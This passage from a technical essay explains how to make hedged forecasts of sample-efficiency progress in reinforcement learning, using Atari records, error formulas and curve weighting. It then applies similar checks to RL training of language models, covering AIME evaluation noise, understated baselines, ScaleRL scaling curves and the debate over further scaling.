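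The same commentator was more cautious about the long run. EfficientZero was about 500 times as sample-efficient as DQN, and another 500-fold improvement would reduce two hours of practice to about 14 seconds, too short to discover the rules of many games. The commentator therefore expected researchers to move from Atari to wider sets of tasks. This prediction has held up better. *NASDAQ*, for example, tests a single method on 87 tasks from four benchmarks, and Peng and colleagues test theirs on Atari, an open-world game and two sets of control tasks.

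In an older forecast from 2016, surveyed AI experts gave a 50% chance that by 2021 an AI system would beat human novices on half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play and with no knowledge specific to the game. When the question was framed differently, they gave a 25% chance that this would take at least 20 years.

It is unclear whether this has happened, because the survey did not say how well a novice plays. One participant in the 2021 discussion tried to estimate EfficientZero's performance after 20 minutes by assuming that its score rose at a constant rate. Its mean score after two hours was about 190% of the human tester's, and a sixth of that is about 32%. That could be enough to beat a novice, but a mean does not show on how many games the agent would win. The 26 games are also easier than Atari games in general.

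Chen and colleagues' agent beats the human tester on more than half of the 26 games. The tester is probably a stronger opponent than a novice, but the agent needs almost two hours of practice, more than five times the 20 minutes (18,000 steps) that the survey allowed. Resolving the forecast would require novices' scores on a broad selection of games and an agent tested after 20 minutes of practice.

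## Making a hedged projection

A hedged projection gives a range of outcomes with probabilities, and the conditions under which they apply. To make one from a record of samples needed, a forecaster can proceed as follows:

1. Start from several growth rates, taken from different fits and periods.
2. Extend them along several curve shapes.
3. Widen the range as the horizon grows.
4. Impose a lower limit on the number of samples.
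5. Weight the curves and combine them into a single distribution.
6. State the conditions on which the forecast depends and the observations that would change it.
7. Record the forecast and score it later.

A projection for Atari at DQN's score could start from the 11-month doubling time in Dorner's fit and the 16-month doubling time between Rainbow and BBF.

### Choosing the curve shape

Suppose the samples needed for a task have fallen 44-fold in five years, so sample efficiency has doubled every 11 months. All four curves below match the first and last sample counts exactly. In the years between, they stay within about 25% of the exponential curve, a smaller difference than many errors in reading values off training curves.

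| Curve | Samples needed three years ago, relative to today | Reduction after two more years | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (the same gain every year) | 9.7 times | 4.5-fold | 44-fold | 1,900-fold |
| Damped (each gain is 10% smaller than the last) | 7.6 times | 2.8-fold | 9-fold | 35-fold |
| S-shaped (limit at a twentieth of today's samples) | 9.5 times | 3.9-fold | 14-fold | 20-fold |
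| Accelerating (each gain is 10% larger than the last) | 12 times | 8-fold | 440-fold | 8 million-fold |

The gains here are in doublings. The damped trend is a standard tool in business forecasting. If the latest yearly gain is b doublings and each later gain is φ times the one before, then

total gain after h years = b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With φ = 0.9 and b = 0.87, as in the table, the total can never exceed 7.9 doublings, or about 230-fold.

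For the S-shaped curve, the samples needed fall exponentially towards a floor F:

S = F + (S₀ − F) × 2^(−t/D)

where S₀ is the number needed today. Sample efficiency, 1/S, then follows the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, with a ceiling of 1/F. The curve is hard to tell from an exponential until S gets close to F.

Fitting the floor to the data does not solve the problem. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 noisy S-curves and tried to estimate their ceilings from the early part. This is hard because, early on, a low ceiling with fast growth looks much like a high ceiling with slow growth. When the curve had reached 5% of its true ceiling, the median estimate was 0.4 times the true value, and estimates stayed too low until the curve reached 30 to 40%. With another common fitting method, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times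 the true ceiling. For sample efficiency, a ceiling that is too low means a floor that is too high, so the fit would typically predict stagnation too early.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, show how easily an S-curve can fit a short series. They fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI systems and got a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because they minimised errors in the time horizons themselves, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. They concede that data alone cannot rule out either shape, and meant the exercise to warn about fragile forecasts.

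Their S-curve passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the time horizon should at most have doubled afterwards. But METR has since reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, more than four times its figure for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The S-curve's projection was therefore wrong, even though the curve fitted the earlier data well.

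Ge and colleagues also explain how a series of S-curves can look like one exponential. If capability is the product of several technologies, and each starts to improve quickly as the previous one levels off, capability keeps growing quickly as long as new technologies keep arriving. Progress on Atari may have worked this way. Dorner suggests that it stalled in 2016 because researchers had already made the easy improvements, and picked up in 2017 when methods that learn the whole distribution of rewards made new ones possible. In that case, a forecaster who extends the exponential is assuming that there will be further breakthroughs.

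A short record cannot rule out acceleration either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, outside the simplest models, we cannot tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will eventually explode. An accelerating curve therefore deserves some weight, but its ten-year figure shows why it also needs a limit.

### Widening the range with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how fast forecast errors grow. They treat progress as a random walk with drift, which for a record of samples means

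log2(S) next year = log2(S) this year − r + noise

Here r is the average yearly gain in doublings and K is the standard deviation of the noise. In an ordinary trend line, an unusually good year has no effect on the years after it, but in a random walk, later progress starts from the new level. A random walk suits a record because researchers can keep using a discovery.

To apply the model, the forecaster notes the record on the same date each year and calculates the m yearly changes in log2(S). Their average gives r and their standard deviation gives K. The forecast for h years ahead then has an error variance of

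K² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from future noise, which adds a variance of K² each year. The h²/m term comes from the error in r, which is an average of m changes and so has a variance of K²/m. Over h years this error grows h-fold, which multiplies its variance by h². Since K is also estimated from m changes, the forecaster should use the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives wider ranges than the normal distribution.

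Dorner's Atari data cover about five years, so m = 5. A doubling time of 11 months gives r = 12/11, or 1.09 doublings a year. The central forecast after two years is therefore 2.18 doublings. If K is half a doubling, the variance is 0.25 × (2 + 4/5) = 0.7, which gives a standard deviation of 0.84. With four degrees of freedom, the 95% range extends 2.78 standard deviations either way, from −0.14 to 4.5 doublings.

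| Years ahead | Central reduction in samples | 95% range | 95% range if r and K were known exactly | Share of the variance due to the short record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5-fold | 0.9-fold to 23-fold | 1.7-fold to 12-fold | 29% |
| 5 | 44-fold | 2-fold to 920-fold | 10-fold to 200-fold | 50% |
| 10 | 1,900-fold | 10-fold to 370,000-fold | 220-fold to 16,000-fold | 67% |

The two sources of variance are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the past rate. A record as short as the Control Suite's supports almost no forecast. With two yearly changes and the same K, the two-year range extends by a factor of almost 7,000 in either direction.

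### How Farmer and Lafond tested the formula

They collected cost data for 66 technologies, mostly chemicals but also computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they pretended to be in a past year, estimated r and K from the five latest yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs. They divided each error by the estimated K to make errors comparable across technologies.

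The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. One reason is that good years tend to follow good years, so the noise does not average out as quickly as independent noise would. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's noise include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The variance becomes

K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ]

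A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors well. In the Atari example, it widens the two-year range to between 0.7-fold and 30-fold, and the ten-year range to between 2-fold and 1.8 million-fold. These figures are rough because the formula is only approximate when m is small. θ averaged only about 0.25 in the individual series, so the larger value may also be compensating for other faults in the model.

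Forecasts became more accurate as m rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as the formula predicts, so a longer record helps. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

The tests probably overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies using each full series, so they already knew that these technologies had improved over the whole period. Someone forecasting reinforcement learning does not know whether it will keep improving over the forecast period.

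Sample efficiency on Atari has also improved faster than almost anything in Farmer and Lafond's data, where only DNA sequencing had a doubling time shorter than 11 months. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier progress. The two lines that Farmer and Lafond fitted to this pattern imply a K of about 0.6 or 0.9 doublings a year for Atari, so the illustrative K of 0.5 is on the low side. With a K of 0.9, the ten-year range runs from no progress to a more than 10 million-fold improvement.

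The formula also ignores the fact that a record, unlike a cost, cannot get worse, so the forecaster should replace any value below 1-fold with "no progress". It does not correct for lucky readings, unequal tuning or a change of benchmark, all of which can bias r.

### Setting a lower limit on samples

BBF needs 400,000 frames to match DQN. A 370,000-fold reduction, the top of the ten-year range, would cut that to about one frame. The upper part of the range is therefore impossible, and the forecaster needs to set a limit on the projected reduction.

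A forecaster can't find the limit from a short series, so they should take one from the task. An agent that knows nothing about Breakout has to see a brick break before it can learn that breaking bricks earns points. A rough value for the limit is the time random play takes to find each kind of reward, plus the length of an episode or two for practice. The value is rough because an agent that explores well will find rewards sooner. The floors that Rybkin and colleagues fitted are unsuitable because a better algorithm could go below them.

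The limit also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Dorner expects that training on related data, practice in simulators or imitation of people could give future agents a reasonable starting policy. Such an agent might need fewer samples on the final task than any agent that starts from nothing. The forecaster should therefore state whether the forecast allows such preparation and whether the samples used for it count toward the total.

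An illustrative limit of 20,000 frames, or about five and a half minutes of play, is one-twentieth of BBF's figure. With the 11-month trend, 96% of the ten-year distribution lies beyond this limit. The forecast at that horizon depends almost entirely on the chosen limit, so the calculation is worth repeating with other limits, such as 5,000 and 80,000 frames.

### Weighting the curves

The table below combines five curves into a forecast for five years ahead. All five use the error formula without the correction for correlated noise. In the S-shaped curve, noise affects only the part above the floor, so no outcome falls below the floor.

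| Curve | Weight | Central reduction | Chance of less than 2-fold | Chance of at least 10-fold | Chance of at least 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 11 months | 20% | 44-fold | 2% | 88% | 25% |
| Exponential, 16 months | 30% | 13-fold | 8% | 60% | 7% |
| Damped | 30% | 9-fold | 12% | 48% | 5% |
| S-shaped | 15% | 14-fold | 2% | 77% | 0% |
| Accelerating | 5% | 440-fold | Under 1% | 99% | 88% |
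| Combined | 100% | 15-fold (median) | 7% | 66% | 13% |

Each combined chance is the weighted average of the chances above it. Averaging the central reductions with the same weights would give a 40-fold reduction, and more than half of that would come from the accelerating curve, which has a weight of 5%.

The weights are a matter of judgement. The 16-month rate gets more weight than the 11-month rate because it is more recent, and the accelerating curve gets little because nothing in the Atari record supports it. Doubling the weight of the damped curve to 60% and cutting each exponential to 10% lowers the chance of a 10-fold reduction from 66% to 60%, and that of a 100-fold reduction from 13% to 10%. About a third of the 13% comes from the accelerating curve, so anyone who relies on the 13% figure should examine that curve's 5% weight.

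The projection partly double counts uncertainty about the rate, since the error formula already allows for a wrong rate and the mixture includes two rates. This makes the range slightly too wide, but the low K and the missing correction for correlated noise make it too narrow.

New data will shift the weights slowly, because after two years the central forecasts of the exponential (11 months) and damped curves differ by only 0.7 doublings, less than the standard deviation of either forecast.

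### Stating the conditions

A trend can break when its causes change. Dorner names several such changes, and the forecaster should pair each with an observation that would prompt a revision of the projection. The numbers in the last column are only suggestions.

| Change | Likely effect on the trend | When to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that learn on the job become a business | Faster at first, because samples cost money | Companies report large savings from needing fewer samples |
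| Tuning gains run out | Slower | Retuning the latest record-holder saves less than 10% of its samples |
| Compute per run stops growing | Slower where extra updates produced the gains | GPU-hours per run stay flat across two years of new records |
| Researchers leave the benchmark | The record stalls even if the field advances | Fewer than three papers a year report the score threshold |
| Agents approach the limit | Slower | The record comes within a factor of two of the limit |

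Commercial use could eventually have the opposite effect and ease the pressure to save samples. Dorner points out that many similar robots at work would produce immense datasets, from which new agents could learn without collecting their own samples.

A conditional forecast turns one of these changes into a number. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for METR's time horizons. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute. Together with the steady past growth of both compute and time horizons, this implies that

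future growth of time horizons = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizons / past growth of compute)

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. OpenAI projects that growth in its own compute spending will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

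Whitfill and colleagues state that their result depends on the assumption that compute, not researchers' labour, limits progress. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own development. Because the assumption is explicit, readers who reject it can tell which part of the forecast to discard.

For sample efficiency, the published and compute-matched rates give two such conditional forecasts. Changes in compute may also give early warning of changes in the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that growth in training compute for leading AI systems will slow by around 2029, and that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years later.

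The error formula gives two more triggers for revising the projection. With the 11-month trend, m = 5 and K = 0.5, the 95% range for one year ends at about a 6-fold reduction, so a larger drop in a single year should prompt a revision. The range for three years starts at a 1.2-fold reduction, so three years without a new record should also prompt one. If BBF's May 2023 record for matching DQN still stands in October 2026, the forecaster should already have given the 11-month trend less weight.

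### Recording and scoring the forecast

People can learn from a forecast only if they can check it, so the record should contain the date, the data used, the task and score threshold, the evaluation protocol, the weights, the limit, the conditions and the resulting probabilities. It should also define which results will count, for example only those from at least five runs on at least 55 games.

The Brier score is a simple way to score a yes-or-no forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 66% to a 10-fold reduction scores 0.12 if it happens and 0.44 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. If a forecast depended on a condition that was not met, the forecaster should leave it unscored but keep it on record, since dropping it quietly would make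 the record look better.

One outcome is weak evidence of whether the ranges were the right width. Farmer and Lafond could judge theirs because they had thousands of forecasts. Dorner's study covers 26 combinations of task and score threshold, so a forecaster could make a projection for each and check whether about 80% of the results fall within the 80% ranges. The results would not be independent, but ranges that missed half of them would clearly be too narrow.

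### Whether such ranges are too wide to use

A ten-year forecast of sample efficiency that ranges from 10-fold to 370,000-fold is largely useless, because it tells readers little more than that progress will probably continue. A forecaster would do better to publish only the forecasts for shorter horizons than to narrow the range artificially.

You can still answer specific questions with a wide range. From 33 years of data on solar panels, Farmer and Lafond calculated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050. The top of this 90% range is 16 times the bottom, but the median of about 85 is high enough that they call even the most aggressive published scenarios too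 pessimistic. When they tested their method on 120 mature technologies, its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values. Those forecasts were of how widely people adopt a technology, so forecasts of sample efficiency may not be as accurate.

A decision usually depends on whether progress passes some threshold. Suppose the robot that needs 58 days of training would be useful to a firm only if training took one day. If the five-curve mixture applied to robots, the chance of a 58-fold reduction within five years would be about 19%, or 15% if the damped curve had a weight of 60%.

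Suppose the firm can spend $50,000 now on a test rig that will earn $500,000 if training fits into a day by then. The rig is worth building if the chance of that is above 10%, which it is under both sets of weights. A $5 million factory that would earn $10 million under the same condition is worth building only if the chance is above 50%. Only the accelerating curve gives a chance that high, and even the 11-month exponential gives just 41%. The firm can build the rig and postpone the factory without settling which of the other curves is right.

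## Applying the same checks to reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the errors described so far can occur here too, and there are new ones because training starts from a model that can already solve some of the problems and because some popular tests have only 30 questions.

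### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, which is known as pretraining. Reinforcement learning then trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, each with some reasoning followed by a final result.
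2. A program checks the results. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each reward.
4. It adjusts the network to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is −0.5, so each correct answer counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. If all 16 are wrong, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only if the pretrained model sometimes succeeds.

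The closest equivalent of an Atari sample is one generated answer, but problems or tokens could also be counted. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem. That makes 1.6 million answers, but only 48,000 different problems. The answers vary in length, up to a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

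Generating answers takes up much of the computation in reinforcement learning on language models, whereas simulating an Atari frame takes very little. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and only 16 updated the network. Researchers therefore usually measure efficiency in GPU-hours. A forecaster should also record the number and length of the answers, because a method that needs fewer but longer answers may not save any computation.

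### Different starting points

Language models start reinforcement learning at very different scores, whereas Atari agents start with random weights and so begin at about the same score under every algorithm. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested several common starting models on AIME'24, the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5 7B scored 3%, Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 21%, and R1-Distill 1.5B scored 29%, although it is the smallest of the three.

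R1-Distill would need hardly any training to reach a score threshold of 30%, while Qwen2.5 7B might never reach it. A record based on this threshold could improve just because researchers switched to a better starting model. R1-Distill also learned by imitating the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The sample counts in papers that start from R1-Distill do not include the samples used to train DeepSeek-R1.

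Even the direction of a change can depend on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tasks outside it, one got better and the other got worse.

The measured effect of training also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Most papers report the share of questions a model solves in one attempt (Pass@1). In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training often raised this share but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, the share solved in one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who allowed at most ten attempts, found no consistent drop in the share solved at least once.

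### The error from 30 questions

Suppose a model answers 30 questions once each and has a 50% chance of solving any of them. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 percentage points. The 95% range runs from 32% to 68%.

Scores from repeated tests on the same questions usually vary less, because a model solves some questions almost every time and others almost never. If it always solves ten of the 30, never solves another ten, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, its score has a standard deviation of 5.3 points between passes. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured similar variation. Most of the standard deviations for AIME'24 in their results table are between 2 and 8 points, although their text gives a range of 5 to 15.

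Averaging ten passes would reduce the 5.3-point error to 1.7 points, but it would not reduce the error from having only 30 questions, which matters if the score is meant to represent a wider range of problems. In this example, drawing a different 30 questions from a large pool with the same mix would add an error of 7.5 points. For a single pass, the two errors combine to the original 9 points, since √(5.3² + 7.5²) ≈ 9.

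### How far scores move without any training

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with different seeds and settings, including temperature and top-p. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and top-p limits that choice to the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to p.

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed (20 passes) | Up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23, a test with 40 questions |
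| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster (five tried) | Up to 8 points on AIME'24 |
| Evaluation software (two packages) | No change for one model, 4.5 points for another |
| Leaving out the prompt format a model was tuned for | Consistently lower |
| A lower limit on answer length | Lower, especially on problems that need long answers |

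The papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues reviewed used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and between 1 and 64 passes. Some cut answers off at about 3,000 tokens and others at about 32,000. If later papers tend to use more favourable settings, scores will rise over time even if training methods do not improve.

### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on the same hardware and software. They tuned the settings for each model and averaged its scores over ten passes each on AIME'24 and AIME'25. The table shows some of the results, with the starting model's score first.

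| Starting model | Training method | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | FastCuRL | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS3 | 28.7% → 29.7% | 22.3% → 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LIMR | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |

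The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. Among the methods that started from R1-Distill 1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust. FastCuRL is borderline. Its gain of 4.7 points on AIME'25 is about 2.3 standard errors, counting only the variation between passes.

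Methods that started from Qwen models without further tuning gained more, but several improved on AIME'24 and not on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. The evidence is that gains on AIME'24, such as LIMR's ten points, disappear on AIME'25. A lower score on AIME'25 is not itself evidence of overfitting, because the starting models also score lower there.

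A trend in final scores would rank these methods misleadingly, because DeepScaleR has the highest score in the table but Open Reasoner Zero improved its starting model by about twice as much. Training a model to imitate written solutions can also raise such scores. OpenThinker2, a 7B model trained this way, scored 53% on AIME'24 and 41% on AIME'25, more than any model in the table.

### Understated baselines

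A gain can also look too large because the starting model's reported score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below the score measured by its developers or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested correctly.

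A model's score before reinforcement learning may be too low because of ordinary testing mistakes, such as a wrong prompt format, a poorly chosen temperature, an answer limit that is too short, or software that fails to recognise correct answers. Training can then raise the score just by teaching the model to write answers in the expected format. A better prompt might produce the same gain without training.

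One of the seven papers reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model's score at 64.3%. If a paper reported 50% for the untrained model and 71.4% after training, the true gain, measured from 64.3%, would be about 7 points.

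Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, because Qwen's official scores come from prompts that include a few solved examples, while some of the papers used none. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. Their check is also not independent of the retests above, because Prabhu worked on both.

The paper on random rewards reported that they often failed with other families of models, such as Llama 3. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines similar claims, including that training on a single problem can work as well as training on a whole dataset. It links the conflicting conclusions to how well the model and task match. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a result on one Qwen model shows how well the training method works in general.

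### Predicting a single run

Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, calls the formulas that relate performance to computation in this field "much messier and bespoke" than those for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues made the most expensive attempt described here to find a reliable one, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

score after C GPU-hours = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

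R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited training. M is the number of GPU-hours the model takes to reach half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The score came from 1,000 maths problems held back from training, with 16 answers to each. Even with one answer per problem, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points, compared with 9 for AIME. Three runs of the same recipe (an algorithm and its settings) gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their middle value.

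Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe named ScaleRL. For their longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and the fitted curve predicted the second half closely. The fit gave A = 64.5%, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909.

This test is weaker than it sounds, because the model had already made most of its gain by the end of the fitted part of the curve. The same is true of the study's other long runs. One can calculate the share of the gain each run had made by that point from the fitted values.

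| Run | Fitted up to | Share of the gain by then | Checked up to | Share of the gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 16,000 GPU-hours | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, large batch | 50,000 GPU-hours | 93% | 100,000 GPU-hours | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 45,000 GPU-hours | 98% |

The second half of the longest run added less than 5% of the total gain, or at most about 3 points, since the total gain cannot exceed 64.5 points. A forecast of no further progress would have been almost as accurate.

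The S-curve still did better than a power law, the usual choice for pretraining. The power law fit gave a ceiling of 100% on the same data and 74% without the first 5,000 hours. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times. Its fitting procedure allowed only ceilings between 45% and 80%, so its error could not have been as large as the power law's, but its estimate was well inside that range.

Cheng and colleagues tested predictions at an earlier stage of training. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. Both shapes fitted the first 200 steps nearly perfectly. After that, the run on maths problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and coding problems flattened like the S-curve. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for maths.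 Khatri and colleagues had mainly tested problems like those used in training.

### Why a predictable run is not a trend

Khatri and colleagues' curve shows how the score rises with compute when the recipe stays the same. A forecaster estimating a doubling time needs to know how quickly new recipes reduce the compute needed for the same score. Even a forecaster who could predict every run perfectly might not know what recipe researchers will use next year.

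New recipes can also raise the ceiling, which a doubling time does not capture. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The original version would never reach a threshold of 55%, so a trend measured at that threshold could start only with the improved version.

Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens is another example. The fitted ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%, but M also rose, from about 2,500 to about 11,300 GPU-hours. Assuming both runs start from a score of 30%, the curves imply the following compute needs.

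| Score threshold | Limit of 14,000 tokens | Limit of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5,300 GPU-hours | 18,800 GPU-hours |
| 62% | Never reached | 43,400 GPU-hours |

Longer answers look worse when judged by the lower threshold, but only they reach the higher one. The curves cross after about 34,000 GPU-hours, so experiments that stopped earlier would favour the shorter limit.

### The dispute over further scaling

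In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning on language models would soon become too expensive to scale much further. His main evidence is a set of charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. For o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model write longer answers, using 100 times as much compute per answer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. A later chart for both models shows a rise from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much training compute, an average of about 16 points per tenfold increase.

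Ord argues that early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning was a small part of it, but that later increases add much more. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would raise the total by only a third. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8.

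Ord also estimates that matching the gain between two generations of GPT models would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure is less certain because it combines the slopes from OpenAI's charts with other researchers' estimates of how pretraining compares with longer answers. The slopes come from one type of test, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts.

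Redwood Research was more optimistic in May 2025, guessing that scores on practical tasks such as software engineering would keep rising steadily for at least two or three more tenfold increases in compute. This fits Ord's slope, which also has a roughly constant gain per tenfold increase. Redwood Research and Ord disagree about how much cheap scaling was left. Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, but that companies had enough compute for about 30 times more. Ord thought o3 had used much less than a typical pretraining run, and that one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 would be the last cheap one. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to settle this.

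Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that better training tasks will help sustain the existing trend in AI progress but probably not exceed it. Some people expected faster progress because companies had so far trained on poor tasks and would soon have much better ones. Greenblatt replies that companies had been improving their tasks all along, so the trend already includes such gains. He estimated that a company could spend a billion dollars on tasks, enough for a million at $1,000 each. He relies on the past steadiness of AI progress and on such cost estimates, and presents no training curves that compare good and bad tasks.

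AI systems have continued to improve since then, as METR's time horizons show. But those results reflect the combined effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer answers, so we can't tell from them how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Ord's calculation also leaves out better algorithms. Redwood Research guessed that training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year and that better algorithms would have the same effect as a further 4.5-fold increase each year. If both applied to reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a 10,000-fold increase in compute would take 3.3 years, compared with 7.4 years from compute growth alone. The 4.5-fold figure is a guess about language models in general, so the size of the difference for reinforcement learning is unknown.

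### What a trend estimate would need

None of these studies provides a sound doubling time for reinforcement learning on language models. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of ScaleRL with four earlier recipes, which they ran themselves on the same starting model, comes closest to a usable dataset. But the recipes span only about nine months of 2025, and the team had tuned its own recipe, ScaleRL, the most. The version based on DeepSeek's recipe also became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

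A better estimate would need:

- recipes from at least three or four years, with the same number of tuning trials for each
- the same starting model for every recipe, and a second model from another family to check whether the results carry over
- about 1,000 test problems, written after the starting models' pretraining, with identical prompts and settings
- at least three runs per recipe, with the number of answers, their length and the GPU-hours recorded throughout
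- a threshold that most recipes reach well before their scores level off

The last condition matters because small errors in the ceiling can cause large errors in estimated compute. ScaleRL's standard curve has a ceiling of 61%. With an assumed starting score of 30%, reaching 55% would take 23% more compute if the ceiling were 59% instead, an error of 0.3 doublings. If the threshold were 60%, the same change in the ceiling would mean the model never reached it.

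AIME scores are much too noisy for this purpose. If scores rise 16 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the 9-point error from one pass over 30 questions is equivalent to a 3.7-fold difference in compute, or almost two doublings.

Five recipes with three runs each, at 4,000 GPU-hours per run, would take 60,000 GPU-hours before any tuning, which is less than Khatri and colleagues spent on their longest run. A second starting model would double the total. Besides the expense, another obstacle is that researchers have used this kind of training widely for only a few years.
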